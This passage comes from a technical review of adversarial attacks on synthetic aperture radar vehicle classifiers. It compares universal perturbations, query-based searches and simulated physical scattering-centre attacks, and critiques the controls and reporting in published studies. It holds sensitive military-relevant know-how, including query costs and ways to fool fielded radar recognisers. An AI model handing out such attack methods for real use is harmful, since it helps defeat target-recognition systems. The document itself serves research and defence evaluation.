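This attacker has less information than the one in the SAMPLE experiments. The pattern doesn't depend on the vehicle's pose, and the surrogate's classes differ from the victim's. For example, MSTAR has no cars or Humvees, and the ten SARSIM objects used include no counterpart to MSTAR's howitzer or air defence gun.

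Eight network architectures served both as surrogates trained on SARSIM and as victims trained on MSTAR. Pairing every surrogate with every victim under four attack methods gave 256 combinations. DeepFool-UAP failed to transfer from the simulated data to the measured data, but the other three methods worked.

| Method | Average over all surrogates | Best surrogate | Average with best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
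| CosSim-UAP | 62.4% | MobileNetV2 | 64.6% |
| DF-UAP | 58.4% | MobileNetV2 | 62.4% |
| GD-UAP | 49.8% | VGG11 | 61.3% |

The headline figure of 64.6% is therefore the highest of the averages, from CosSim-UAP on MobileNetV2 at a budget of 16/255. An attacker with no access to the victims could not have known which surrogate to choose. This hardly matters for CosSim-UAP, whose average over all surrogates is only two points lower, but with GD-UAP the best surrogate beat the average by more than eleven points.

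Each victim made errors at roughly the same rate whichever surrogate network the researchers used to compute the pattern. As the theory of transfer suggested, this may be partly because some victims are fragile and might make errors under almost any change to the image.

### Random noise as a control

The researchers tested that possibility by adding random noise to the same images. Uniform noise changed each pixel by a random amount within the same limit as the universal pattern. All eight networks had classified the 1,000 test images correctly beforehand, so every error on the noisy images was new.

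The table gives the percentage of images fooled at 16/255, with MobileNetV2 as the surrogate for both attacks. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Victim | Uniform noise | DF-UAP | CosSim-UAP | Noise of equal energy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 87 |
| DenseNet121 | 62.9 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 81 |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.4 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 77 |
| AlexNet | 24.5 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 47 |
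| VGG11 | 6.4 | 51.2 | 53.0 | 22 |
| ResNet50 | 2.6 | 67.0 | 69.2 | 14 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.2 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 3 |
| AConvNet | 0 | 38.3 | 45.3 | 1 |
| Average | 26.7 | 62.4 | 64.6 | 42 |

ShuffleNetV2 and AConvNet are at opposite extremes. On ShuffleNetV2, the DF-UAP pattern fooled only 3.7 percentage points more images than noise did, so almost any pattern of this strength works as a universal perturbation against that network. On AConvNet, noise caused no errors, so the pattern's 38.3% success rate must come from something the surrogate learned on SARSIM. Averaged over the eight victims, the success rate of uniform noise was about two fifths that of the best universal pattern.

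Even this comparison probably favours the attack, because an optimised pattern tends to push most pixels to the limit, whereas uniform noise spreads its changes evenly between zero and the limit. This is especially likely in *An Empirical Study*, where the optimiser's step size was 0.1. The first step moves nearly every pixel by that amount, which already exceeds the limit of 16/255 (about 0.063). If nearly all pixels end at the limit, the pattern's root-mean-square change is 16/255, compared with 9.2/255 for the noise.

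Uniform noise with a limit of about 27.7/255 would have the same root-mean-square change as such a pattern. The researchers tested uniform noise at 24/255 and 32/255, and the last column of the table interpolates between these results. Their results for Gaussian noise provide a check on this method. At the strongest setting they tested, Gaussian noise fooled 30.1% of images on average, and interpolating between the uniform noise results gives 30.2% for the same root-mean-square change.

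On this estimate, the universal pattern does no better than noise against ShuffleNetV2, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. Against the other five networks, it averages about 57%, compared with 17% for noise of equal energy. The attack therefore transfers from SARSIM to MSTAR, but the evidence comes only from those five networks. A direct test would compare the universal pattern with a random pattern with every pixel at plus or minus 16/255, or with a shuffled copy of itself.

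A larger budget does not make the evidence stronger.

| Budget | Uniform noise, average | CosSim-UAP, average |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8.6% | 36.8% |
| 16/255 | 26.7% | 64.6% |
| 24/255 | 37.8% | 73.6% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 79.3% |

The gap between the pattern and the noise is widest at 16/255, at about 38 percentage points, and then narrows. At 24/255, noise fooled ShuffleNetV2 more often than any of the three universal patterns (85.1%, against 83.2% for the best pattern). At 32/255, the attack succeeded 79.3% of the time, but noise alone would account for more than half of that, so reporting only the success rate would be misleading.

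On SAMPLE, by contrast, noise with the same limit caused almost no errors, perhaps partly because the attacked networks were classifying images they had been trained on. The networks' training and input sizes may also matter, so a noise result from one study cannot be used as the control for another.

### Which classes change, and into what

Results also differ widely between vehicles, which the averages do not show. The DF-UAP pattern fooled AlexNet on all 100 images of the 2S1 howitzer but on only 14 of the 100 images of the T72 tank. The CosSim-UAP pattern gave similar results. The next table shows how many of the 100 images in each class each victim misclassified. The published class tables do not include a budget, but their totals match the results at 16/255.

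| True class | AlexNet | VGG11 | DenseNet121 | AConvNet | Average of all eight victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 86 | 97.1 |
| D7 | 98 | 89 | 100 | 81 | 94.0 |
| BTR60 | 99 | 89 | 98 | 70 | 90.9 |
| ZIL131 | 77 | 67 | 98 | 58 | 80.5 |
| T62 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 55 | 80.1 |
| BRDM2 | 89 | 69 | 91 | 46 | 75.8 |
| ZSU234 | 88 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 59.4 |
| BMP2 | 10 | 13 | 63 | 55 | 30.8 |
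| BTR70 | 2 | 4 | 37 | 0 | 21.4 |
| T72 | 11 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 15.9 |

For several classes, a network misclassified either nearly all the images or almost none. AlexNet misclassified 88 images of the ZSU234 air defence gun and VGG11 none, which accounts for 8.8 points of the 14.4-percentage-point difference between the two networks' averages. The number of fully independent tests is therefore closer to the number of classes than to the 1,000 images, and a small change in the choice of vehicles could change the average substantially.

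The misclassified images mostly receive a few labels, which the researchers call dominant labels. Of the 88 ZSU234 images that AlexNet misclassified, it labelled 62 as T72, 22 as ZIL131 and 4 as BMP2. BMP2 was a dominant label for all eight victim models, and T72 was one for all except DenseNet121. DenseNet121 misclassified every T72 image but still classified most T62 images correctly.

The classes that models often mistake other targets for are mostly the ones that resist the attack, which is why T72 comes last in the table. But ResNet50 misclassified 66 of the 100 BMP2 images, even though every victim model often mistook other targets for BMP2.

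These dominant labels vary between attacks on MSTAR. In the image-specific attacks described earlier, misclassifications were concentrated in BRDM2, a class that universal patterns moved images out of.

The clustering also limits the success rate. If a pattern sends every image to one label, images that belong to that class are still classified correctly, so success cannot exceed 90% on a balanced test with ten classes. At 32/255, CosSim-UAP reached 90.0% on DenseNet121. Uniform noise reached 89.3% on ShuffleNetV2, so strong noise probably also sends nearly all images to one class. Results by class for noise would show whether the dominant labels come from the pattern or from the victim model, but the researchers do not report them.

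### Filtering and speckle

Further processing between the radar and the classifier might destroy the perturbation, so the researchers altered the attacked images in four ways. The table gives the average success of CosSim-UAP over the eight victim models.

| Alteration | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 64.6% | 79.3% |
| Added white noise | 32.3% | 62.8% | 78.8% |
| Multiplicative noise, similar to speckle | 19.9% | 49.3% | 68.0% |
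| Gaussian filter | 22.6% | 59.1% | 76.3% |
| Median filter | 37.7% | 64.2% | 78.5% |

Multiplicative noise reduced the attack's success the most. At 16/255, it cut the success rate from 45.3% to 20.6% against AConvNet, but only from 77.4% to 71.9% against ShuffleNetV2. The largest drop was therefore on a network where the attack clearly outperformed noise. ShuffleNetV2 makes errors under noise anyway, so adding more could hardly help it.

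The Gaussian filter, which blurs the image slightly, had the opposite effect. It lowered attack success by 18.5 points on ShuffleNetV2, 13.8 on DenseNet121 and 6.7 on MobileNetV2, but by less than 3 points on AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet50. It changed almost nothing on AConvNet and SqueezeNet. The first three networks are also the ones on which noise of equal energy seems to work as well as the pattern. This may be because fine-grained, noise-like changes cause many of their errors and blurring removes these changes. On the other five, the effective part of the pattern is apparently smooth enough to survive the blurring.

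The median filter sometimes even raised the success rate, from 45.3% to 55.7% on AConvNet at 16/255 and from 10.6% to 24.6% at 8/255. The filter may explain this increase better than the attack does. A median filter removes any bright point that fills less than half its window, and this window was seven pixels by seven. It could easily erase the scattering centres that the network uses to recognise a vehicle. The researchers report no error rates for filtered images without the pattern, so the table cannot show how much of the success after filtering is due to the attack.

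### Patterns from a generator network

Other SAR studies assume a less restricted attacker. In 2021, Wang and colleagues applied the original accumulation method to SAR images and reported high success rates. *SAR-GPA* (2022) also examined whether universal perturbations exist for SAR networks. Later work replaced the accumulation method with a generator.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the basic version, in which a universal adversarial network (UAN) turns a list of random numbers into a pattern. The attacker scales the pattern to the budget, adds it to training images and updates the UAN according to the target model's response, while the target model's weights stay fixed. After training, different random numbers give different patterns, so the attacker has many universal perturbations instead of one.

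The universal local adversarial network (ULAN) adapts this idea to SAR by perturbing only the area around the vehicle. Its generator produces a pattern of 44 by 44 pixels, a quarter of the 88 by 88 image that the classifier receives. The attack uses the centre of a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to a VGG16 surrogate to place the pattern. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) had already combined a generator with a map of important pixels, though not for SAR vehicles.

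A classifier may crop the scene differently than the attacker expected, so that a perturbation covering the whole expected crop arrives shifted and partly cut off. ULAN's designers call this perturbation offset. To test its effect, they perturbed one 88 by 88 crop of each MSTAR image, put it back into the full 128 by 128 frame, and cropped the frame again at random. The table shows the average accuracy of six victim models, which classified about 96% of the clean images correctly.

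| Generator | Area changed | Accuracy, same crop | Accuracy, new crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULAN | 44 by 44, around the vehicle | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| UAN | 88 by 88 | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| U-Net | 88 by 88 | 18.8% | 47.4% |
| ResNet generator | 88 by 88 | 24.5% | 47.7% |

With the same crop, ULAN was slightly weaker than the UAN, although it changed only a quarter of the area. With a new crop, ULAN was nearly as effective as before, while the other methods became much weaker. In targeted attacks, the new crop reduced ULAN's average success from 84.9% to 81.1% and the UAN's from 91.4% to 47.5%.

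The small size of the pattern is only part of the reason. ULAN shifts its pattern by up to five pixels at random during training, so the generator learns patterns that still work when moved. With the pattern enlarged to the full 88 by 88 pixels, more than 80% of the adversarial images still worked after a new crop. The ULAN paper attributes this to the random shifts in training. An attacker who wants a pattern for the whole frame could presumably train it with random shifts too.

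ULAN also needs little data. With only 50 training images, five per class, the victim models' average accuracy after the attack was 21.8%, barely higher than with the full training set. On FUSAR-Ship, the small ship dataset, the attack lowered average accuracy from 73.2% to 30.3%.

None of these figures measures transfer to an unseen model, because the generator learns from the victim's outputs and gradients. The attacker no longer needs access to the victim once the generator is trained, a setting the ULAN paper calls "semi-white-box". ULAN's success rate of about 79% (from the earlier formula, $1-R/A$) is therefore not comparable with the 64.6% of CosSim-UAP, whose attacker never had access to the victim or its training images. For the same reason, ULAN's results do not contradict the earlier finding that perturbations confined to the vehicle transfer poorly.

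*Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack for DNN-Based Models of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) then introduced the transferable universal adversarial network (TUAN), which trains such a generator for transfer by pairing it with an attenuator, as TAN does. Both networks are U-Nets, chosen to help when the attacker has few images. In both untargeted and targeted tests, TUAN reportedly achieves higher black-box success with less visible changes than other recent universal attacks. As with TAN, a convincing test would compare TUAN against both noise of equal energy and the same generator trained without an attenuator.

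| | Attacker's data | Access to the victim during training | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosSim-UAP with SARSIM | Simulated images of other vehicles | None | One pattern for many networks |
| ULAN | MSTAR training images, or 50 of them | Full | A pattern that survives a new crop |
| TUAN | Few SAR images | None | Transfer with little data |

More recent SAR work uses other approaches. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), for example, bends the image by moving a set of control points instead of adding a pattern. It changes the background more than the target because changes to the background are harder to notice.

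### Why one pattern can fool many images

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) suggest in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* that universal perturbations may be even more surprising than ordinary adversarial examples. Researchers have explained why universal perturbations exist in two main ways.

According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the researchers who discovered universal perturbations explained them geometrically, arguing that a network's decision boundaries near different images are correlated. If the nearest boundary lies in a similar direction from many images, one step in that direction crosses it for all of them.

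The second explanation is that a universal pattern may contain features that the network recognises strongly enough to override those of the vehicle. For photographs, this would move most images to one dominant class, and experiments with 1,000 classes have found such a class. *An Empirical Study* found several dominant labels, so it proposes a variant in which the pattern's false features combine with the vehicle's real ones, and the mixture may support a third class that neither would support alone.

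Their class results fit this hypothesis, but a much simpler model would produce most of the same results. Suppose a linear classifier gives class $k$ the score $f_k(x)=w_k\cdot x+b_k$. Adding the pattern changes the score to

$$f_k(x+\delta)=f_k(x)+w_k\cdot\delta .$$

The last term is the same for every image, so the pattern adds a fixed amount to each class's score. For example, it might add 6 points to T72, 5 to BMP2 and nothing to the other classes. A ZSU234 image that scores 10 for its own class, 6 for T72 and 3 for BMP2 is then classified as T72, because those scores become 10, 12 and 8. A 2S1 image that scores 10 for its own class, 4 for T72 and 7 for BMP2 is classified as BMP2, because its scores become 10, 10 and 12. Some BMP2 images will be classified as T72, but no image already classified as T72 can change class, because no other class gains more.

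Without any mixing of features, this model produces several dominant labels, a dominant label that resists attack, and classes in which the attack fools the network on almost all images or almost none. But it also predicts that every victim has at least one class with no errors, and under CosSim-UAP only five of the eight did. In the other three, the class with the fewest errors had 2 on AlexNet, 8 on MobileNetV2 and 25 on DenseNet121. The real networks are therefore not linear, though that would be true under either explanation.

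Ten classes are too few to distinguish between the explanations. It is remarkable if most errors land on one label out of 1,000, but with ten classes even random labelling would put a tenth of the images on each. If two or three labels are more common, that may only reflect which vehicles are hardest for the network to distinguish. The agreement between victims is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight were trained on the same images of the same ten vehicles.

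A more informative experiment would test each victim on the pattern alone, added to a blank image. The linear model predicts that the victim would usually output the strongest dominant label. If it output some other class, and real images still moved to the dominant labels, that would support the idea that features combine. Researchers could also retrain the victims without T72 and BMP2 and test whether the pattern still works. A pattern that depends on those two labels would lose much of its effect.

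## Experiments with a limited number of queries to the victim

An attacker who can query the victim can use its replies to improve a perturbation step by step, even without a surrogate, whereas a universal pattern has to work without any replies. The success rate of a query-based attack means little unless the number of queries is also reported.

### Scores, labels and the cost of a gradient

*Blacklight* (2020), a paper on detecting query attacks, divides them into score-based attacks, which use the victim's confidence in each class, and decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. Scores give the attacker more information because they can change while the label stays the same. If a change to the image lowers the victim's confidence in T72 from 95% to 91%, the attacker knows that it helped, even though the label is still T72.

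With scores, the attacker can measure the gradient directly. For each pixel $i$, the attacker submits one image with that pixel slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is the size of the change, $e_i$ is an image that is zero except at pixel $i$, and the attacker computes the loss $L$ from the returned scores. A 128 by 128 image has 16,384 pixels, so one gradient takes 32,768 queries, and ten steps of PGD take 327,680. According to *From Head to Tail* (2025), commercial face-recognition services charge $0.001 or more per call, and the table uses $0.001.

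| What the attacker varies | Free values | Queries for one gradient | Queries for ten steps | Price of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, 128 by 128 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 327,680 | $328 |
| Every pixel, 88 by 88 crop | 7,744 | 15,488 | 154,880 | $155 |
| 44 by 44 area around the vehicle | 1,936 | 3,872 | 38,720 | $39 |
| 16 by 16 grid of blocks, each 8 by 8 pixels | 256 | 512 | 5,120 | $5 |

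Using fewer free values reduces the number of queries the attack needs but also weakens it. A pattern of blocks can follow only the part of the gradient that is constant within each block. If the gradient varied at random from pixel to pixel, its cosine similarity with the block pattern would be only 0.125, and the perturbation in the earlier linear example would have to be eight times as long. With a smoother gradient, the increase in length would be smaller.

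The attacker can also change all the pixels at once in a random direction and measure how the score responds. Adding up $B$ perpendicular directions, each weighted by its measured effect, gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{B/d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For a 128 by 128 image, 100 directions give a cosine of 0.08. A cosine of 0.3 takes about 1,475 directions, or 2,950 queries at two per direction. The weakly aligned surrogate in the linear example also had a cosine of 0.3, so it matched the gradient as well as an estimate from almost 3,000 queries.

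### Searching without a gradient

Random search does not use the gradient. The attacker proposes a change to the image, submits the changed image, and keeps the change if the score of the true class falls. Each trial uses one query, however many pixels it alters.

Evolutionary search works on a whole population of candidate perturbations. In differential evolution, the variant most common in SAR work, the attacker builds a new candidate $v$ from three existing ones, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

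$$v=a+F(b-c)$$

The constant $F$ sets the step size. A new candidate replaces an old one if the victim's score for the true class is lower. The method suits few-pixel attacks because pixel positions are whole numbers and have no ordinary gradient. In these attacks, each candidate is a short list of positions and brightness values. A population of 100 that evolves for 50 generations uses 5,100 queries, including 100 for the initial population.

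Better search methods can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports that its method needed 96.9% to 99.95% fewer queries than ZOO on small optical images. ZOO is an early attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time.

A surrogate can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that starts from a perturbation designed to transfer. In the SAMPLE experiments, about 25% of the PGD perturbations computed from simulated images fooled the victim at the first attempt. An attacker with query access would need only one query for each of those images and could use the remaining queries on the others.

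An average query count that covers only successful attacks leaves out the queries used in failed ones. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), for example, limits each attack to 10,000 queries and averages over successful attacks only. If half the attacks succeeded after 200 queries and the other half failed after reaching the limit, the reported average would be 200, although the attacker would have used an average of 5,100 queries per image.

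### Following the boundary with labels alone

A label gives no sign of progress until it flips, so a label-only attack works at the decision boundary, where small changes do flip it. HopSkipJump is a standard example. As *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes, an untargeted attack begins by blending the original image with more and more uniform noise until the victim misclassifies it. The attack then repeats three steps, which *PopSkipJump* (2021) sets out:

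1. It searches along the line between the misclassified image and the original by repeated halving, to find a point close to the boundary. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
2. It submits $B$ slightly different versions of that point, each moved in a random direction $u_i$. It records $s_i=1$ if the victim still names the true class and $s_i=-1$ if not. The average of $s_iu_i$ estimates the direction that leads back to the true class.
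3. It moves the image the opposite way, further into the wrong class, and returns to the first step.

*Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (2023) uses 100 versions of the image for each estimate. On a 128 by 128 image, an estimate from 100 labels has a cosine of about 0.06 with the true direction, not much worse than the 0.08 for an estimate from scores along 100 directions. One round then takes at least 110 queries, so a limit of 1,000 queries allows about nine rounds.

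The attack starts from a misclassified image and uses queries only to bring it closer to the original. It succeeds if the perturbation falls below a chosen size within the query budget. On MSTAR, the starting point would depend heavily on the victim. AConvNet resisted uniform noise far better than ShuffleNetV2 did, so an attack on it would have to start much further from the original.

### A search with 1,000 queries on MSTAR

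Peng and colleagues give the clearest query budget in the SAR work in their 2022 scattering-model study, which uses the query attack Sparse-RS as a baseline. Sparse-RS is a score-based random search that may change only a limited number of pixels, though by any amount. At each step it replaces some of the altered pixels with others and keeps the new set if it works better. Peng and colleagues allowed it 1,000 queries per image, about 1% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient by finite differences at 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of most of their networks.

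The table compares it with a white-box version of PGD under the same pixel limits. The tight limit was 50 pixels for AConvNet, which takes 88 by 88 images, and 342 for the other networks. The loose limit was 96 pixels for AConvNet and 678 for the others.

| Victim | Sparse-RS, tight limit | White-box PGD, tight limit | Sparse-RS, loose limit | White-box PGD, loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 97.7% | 92.7% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
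| ShuffleNetV2 | 94.0% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.0% | 76.8% | 87.8% | 90.7% |
| AlexNet | 74.9% | 90.1% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| SqueezeNet | 39.0% | 77.1% | 47.2% | 91.2% |
| ResNet50 | 24.9% | 30.4% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| VGG11 | 20.1% | 21.0% | 32.6% | 44.7% |
| AConvNet | 17.6% | 40.0% | 29.7% | 77.6% |
| Average | 55.9% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 80.4% |

At the tight limit, an attack using 1,000 scores was 85% as successful as one with full access to the network. But the four victims at the top of the table are the architectures that uniform noise fooled most often in the tests with SARSIM, so changing randomly chosen pixels might fool them as well. Peng and colleagues report no control for this. Noise rarely fooled the other four, so their average of 25% is better evidence that the feedback itself helped.

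Peng and colleagues give the cap on queries but no median or average, so their results don't show whether an attack usually succeeded on its third query or needed 900. They also don't compare query counts with their own attack, which adds artificial scattering centres to the image and follows the network's gradients. That attack refines 100 candidates for up to 90 steps, which takes up to 9,000 gradient calculations per image, so its higher success rates don't measure query efficiency.

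Another problem is that seven of the eight networks receive enlarged images, and Sparse-RS altered the enlarged version, which an outsider would not normally control. When Peng and colleagues shrank the attacked images to 88 by 88 pixels and enlarged them again, average success at the tight limit fell from 55.9% to 4.5%. This step leaves AConvNet's images unchanged, so the average for the other seven networks must have been about 2.6%. A median filter reduced success across all eight to 0.1%.

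Peng and colleagues applied resizing and filtering after the search had finished, so these figures do not show that either would stop a query attack. An attacker who queried the complete system, including the filter, would see that isolated bright pixels had no effect and would keep other changes. The search might then need more queries, but the experiment cannot show how many.

### Few-pixel and evolutionary attacks without a count

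Other SAR studies use feedback from a classifier but do not report how many queries they used. *A Multi-Objective Optimization Method in the Frequency Domain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the search to four numbers. The attack changes one frequency component of the image, which adds a faint striped texture to the whole scene. Two of the numbers select the component and two set its new value. An evolutionary search looks for settings that lower the score of the true class and keep the image similar to the original.

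Liu and colleagues tested their attack on five networks, using one image from each of four MSTAR classes. They report that it changed the label in 16 of the 20 cases, including all eight on VGG16 and AConvNet. Two general score-based attacks, Square Attack and SimBA, succeeded in six and five of those eight cases, respectively, with 10,000 iterations each. Liu and colleagues write that every rival method failed on at least one AConvNet image, but in their results Square Attack fooled AConvNet on all four.

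Four images are too few to estimate a success rate, and Liu and colleagues give neither the population size nor the number of generations, so it is unclear whether using four parameters reduced the number of queries. The approach may still have a practical advantage if a service rounds its scores. VGG16 classified one of the original images with a reported confidence of 100%. With rounding, tiny test changes would leave that figure at 100% and a finite-difference gradient would be zero, but a search that tries large changes can still make progress.

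*Local Aggregative Attack on SAR Image Classification Models*, by Du, Bi and colleagues, also uses differential evolution. The attack makes small changes in selected areas of the image, guided by the classifier's output probabilities. The abstract reports high success but no query count.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition*, trained a generator that changes fewer than eight pixels and cuts the victims' accuracy to below 13%. It takes less than 0.0025 seconds per image, while the local aggregative attack and three other methods each take at least 0.0971 seconds. Running time on the attacker's computer is a poor guide to the number of queries, because an attack can compute for a long time between queries. The generator was also trained using a network's gradients. Wan and colleagues call that network a surrogate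 but give it the same symbol as the victim, and they leave the black-box case to future work.

An attack that searches without gradients can still require access to the model. *DE-JSMA* (Jin, Li and Pan, 2023) uses differential evolution to choose new values for important pixels, and reached 100% untargeted success by changing 0.31% of the image. But it finds those pixels with a saliency map, which the underlying method computes from the network's derivatives. *Attention Heat Map-Based Black-Box Local Adversarial Attack* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) selects regions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network's layers, so an attacker without access to the victim could do this only on a surrogate.

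If the search runs on a surrogate, the attacker can query it without limit, and the result is a transfer attack. *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* uses differential evolution to choose the positions and strengths of scattering centres and reports an average success rate of 35.81% on ten models, but its abstract does not specify which model the search queried. By contrast, Lemeire and colleagues label the main result of their gradient-free search for reflector layouts as white-box.

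Work on optical images shows that better reporting is possible. *Back in Black* (2021), for instance, lists success rates alongside average query counts for attacks on ImageNet classifiers.

### Who could obtain an answer

In 2024, Peng and colleagues argued that a military operator would not expose its recogniser through a cloud service. Query attacks are also doubtful in this setting because a fielded recogniser takes images from its own radar, so each query would require arranging a real scene and waiting for the radar to pass. At one scene a day, 1,000 queries would take almost three years, and estimating one full gradient by finite differences would take about 90 years. Putting several vehicles in each scene would shorten this, but the attacker would still have to learn how the system had classified each one.

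The argument is strong for a closed military system but does not cover every source of feedback. Commercial radar imagery is now common. Lemeire and colleagues count 48 ICEYE satellites and seven Capella Space satellites in operation in June 2025. A company that analysed images uploaded by its customers would answer digital queries quickly, and 1,000 queries would cost about a dollar at the face-recognition price. The company could look for attackers, since nearly all the queries in an attack are slight variations of one image. *Blacklight* detected one label-only attack after fewer than 40 queries on average.

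If the attacker's target is a military system, the commercial model is only a surrogate. In tests by Peng and colleagues, perturbations that Sparse-RS found on one MSTAR network fooled the others 27.8% of the time on average, even though all the networks were trained on the same images.

An attacker with a captured or exported system can query it without limit. At one millisecond per image, estimating a full gradient takes 33 seconds. The attacker might also extract the weights, which would make queries unnecessary. An insider could likewise submit test images or copy the model. In either case, the operator could retrain the network after discovering the breach, and the attacker would again depend on transfer.

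An attacker who can only observe the opponent's actions has the least information. They may be able to infer a label by placing decoys and watching which ones the opponent attacks, but this feedback is delayed, and a human analyst or another sensor may have overruled the classifier. *PopSkipJump* adapts the boundary search to classifiers whose outputs vary at random, but this noise increases the number of queries needed. If each inferred label were right 80% of the time, a majority vote over five observations per query would be right 94% of the time.

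A few dozen queries could not guide a search through thousands of pixels, but an attacker could use them to choose among perturbations prepared in advance. If each of five perturbations had an independent 25% chance of fooling the system, at least one would work 76% of the time. Perturbations computed on similar surrogate models would probably fail together, so the real chance would be lower.

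## Simulated physical attacks and the record from real systems

The radar forms its image from echoes, so an attacker without access to the victim's computer can change the image the classifier receives only by changing what the radar receives. Most of the attacks described so far instead add the perturbation directly to a finished image. A smaller group of studies limits the perturbation to what an object on the ground might produce and simulates the result.

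### Why an echo is harder to control than a pixel

A pixel attack on an 88 by 88 image can set 7,744 values independently. An object on the ground gives the attacker much less control, because its echo spreads over several neighbouring pixels and varies in strength with the radar's viewing direction. In *SAIPAS*, for example, the attacker adds four metal reflectors to the scene and can adjust only 13 numbers.

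The added echo also combines with the echo that the radar already receives from the same patch of ground. If the two have strengths $a$ and $b$ and differ in phase by $\psi$, the pixel shows

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\cos\psi}.$$

Two echoes of strength 0.5 can combine to give any value from 0 to 1, depending on their relative phase. At MSTAR's centre frequency, the wavelength is about 3.1 centimetres. Moving an object 0.8 centimetres towards the radar shortens the round trip by about half a wavelength, so echoes that reinforced each other now cancel.

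Researchers have modelled physical changes in several ways. Peng and colleagues (2022) added artificial scattering centres to the image. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, did the same but kept them on the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues calculated the echoes of real reflector shapes, and Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, changed how strongly a simulated vehicle's surface reflects radar.

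| Study | What the attacker changes | Viewing direction | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (2022) | One to three scattering centres | Known | Measured, with simulated echoes added |
| Ye and colleagues | One to three scattering centres, on the vehicle only | Known | Measured, with simulated echoes added |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Usually four reflectors | Unknown | Measured, with simulated echoes added |
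| Cui and colleagues | Reflectivity of the vehicle's surface | Many azimuths, one elevation | Entirely simulated |

In 2024, Peng and colleagues suggested that a device that alters radar pulses as it reflects them might deliver their pixel perturbations to a radar. Lemeire and colleagues note that the necessary surfaces are still under development.

### Adding scattering centres

Peng and colleagues (2022) described each added scattering centre by seven numbers and made none brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle. On 1,000 MSTAR images, with full access to the network under attack, one added centre fooled the eight networks 53.7% of the time on average, two 77.1%, and three 87.2%.

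Success was much lower without access to the victim. Three centres computed on one network fooled the others 25.7% of the time on average, and the best surrogate, VGG11, reached 33.0%. All the networks had the same training images, and the attacker computed each perturbation for the exact image under attack. A version of PGD that could freely change a similar number of pixels transferred 44.3% of the time, so requiring the change to look like an echo apparently reduced transfer considerably.

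The added centres survived processing better than pixel changes did. In white-box tests, a median filter lowered the success rate of attacks using three added centres from 87.2% to 62.7%, and lowered PGD's rate, with a per-pixel limit, from 53.8% to 7.6%. But PGD's limit was only about 1.4/255, because Peng and colleagues matched the average change per pixel across the attacks. PGD at the usual 16/255 might have survived the filter better.

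Their defence experiment gives a clearer reason to study the two kinds of attack separately. An ordinary AConvNet classified 8.1% of images correctly when the attacker added three centres. Training on images with added centres raised this to 46.3% and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Training on PGD perturbations raised the figure only to 10.9%, although it protected the network well against PGD itself. A developer who tests a recogniser only with small pixel perturbations could therefore miss its weakness to added echoes.

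The simulation simplifies how echoes combine. Peng and colleagues add the pixel magnitudes of the new centres' image to those of the vehicle's image, and justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform. But linearity holds only before the computer takes the magnitudes, so their method treats every new echo as if it reinforced the existing one. The error should be small where the original image is dark and largest at the vehicle's own bright points.

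The search starts from positions on the vehicle or in its shadow, and the shadow positions raise another problem. A scattering centre in the shadow can change the classification a great deal because the shadow shows the vehicle's outline. But hardly any of the radar's signal reaches the ground there, so a real object in the shadow would return almost no echo. Ye and colleagues also point out that the shadow moves when the radar's direction changes, whereas an object attached to the vehicle moves with the vehicle.

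Ye and colleagues' on-target scatterer attack adds a term to the loss that pulls each scattering centre back towards the vehicle. They tested it on nine classifiers, eight of them convolutional networks, with 100 MSTAR images that all nine had classified correctly. They report much higher success than the 2022 attack when only centres on the vehicle count. This comparison favours the new method, because the 2022 attack could place centres in the shadow during its search, and Ye and colleagues discarded those centres when they scored it. A fairer test would have limited the 2022 attack's search to the vehicle.

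The on-target attack had full access to each classifier, and Ye and colleagues report no transfer test. They also add magnitudes without accounting for phase, although the phase of the existing echoes matters most on the vehicle, where they place the perturbation. The attack therefore corrects one unrealistic assumption but depends more heavily on the assumption that magnitudes can be added.

### Scattering centres computed from simulated images

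In a small test in their 2024 study, Peng and colleagues gave the attacker no access to the victim model or to any measured images. They computed three scattering centres from each of 100 simulated SAMPLE images, ten per class, and added them to the matching measured images. The surrogate was ResNet-18, either in its original form or after the fine-tuning and search described earlier.

The table compares the results with those of ordinary PGD on the same four victims, from the main experiment with 1,345 images.

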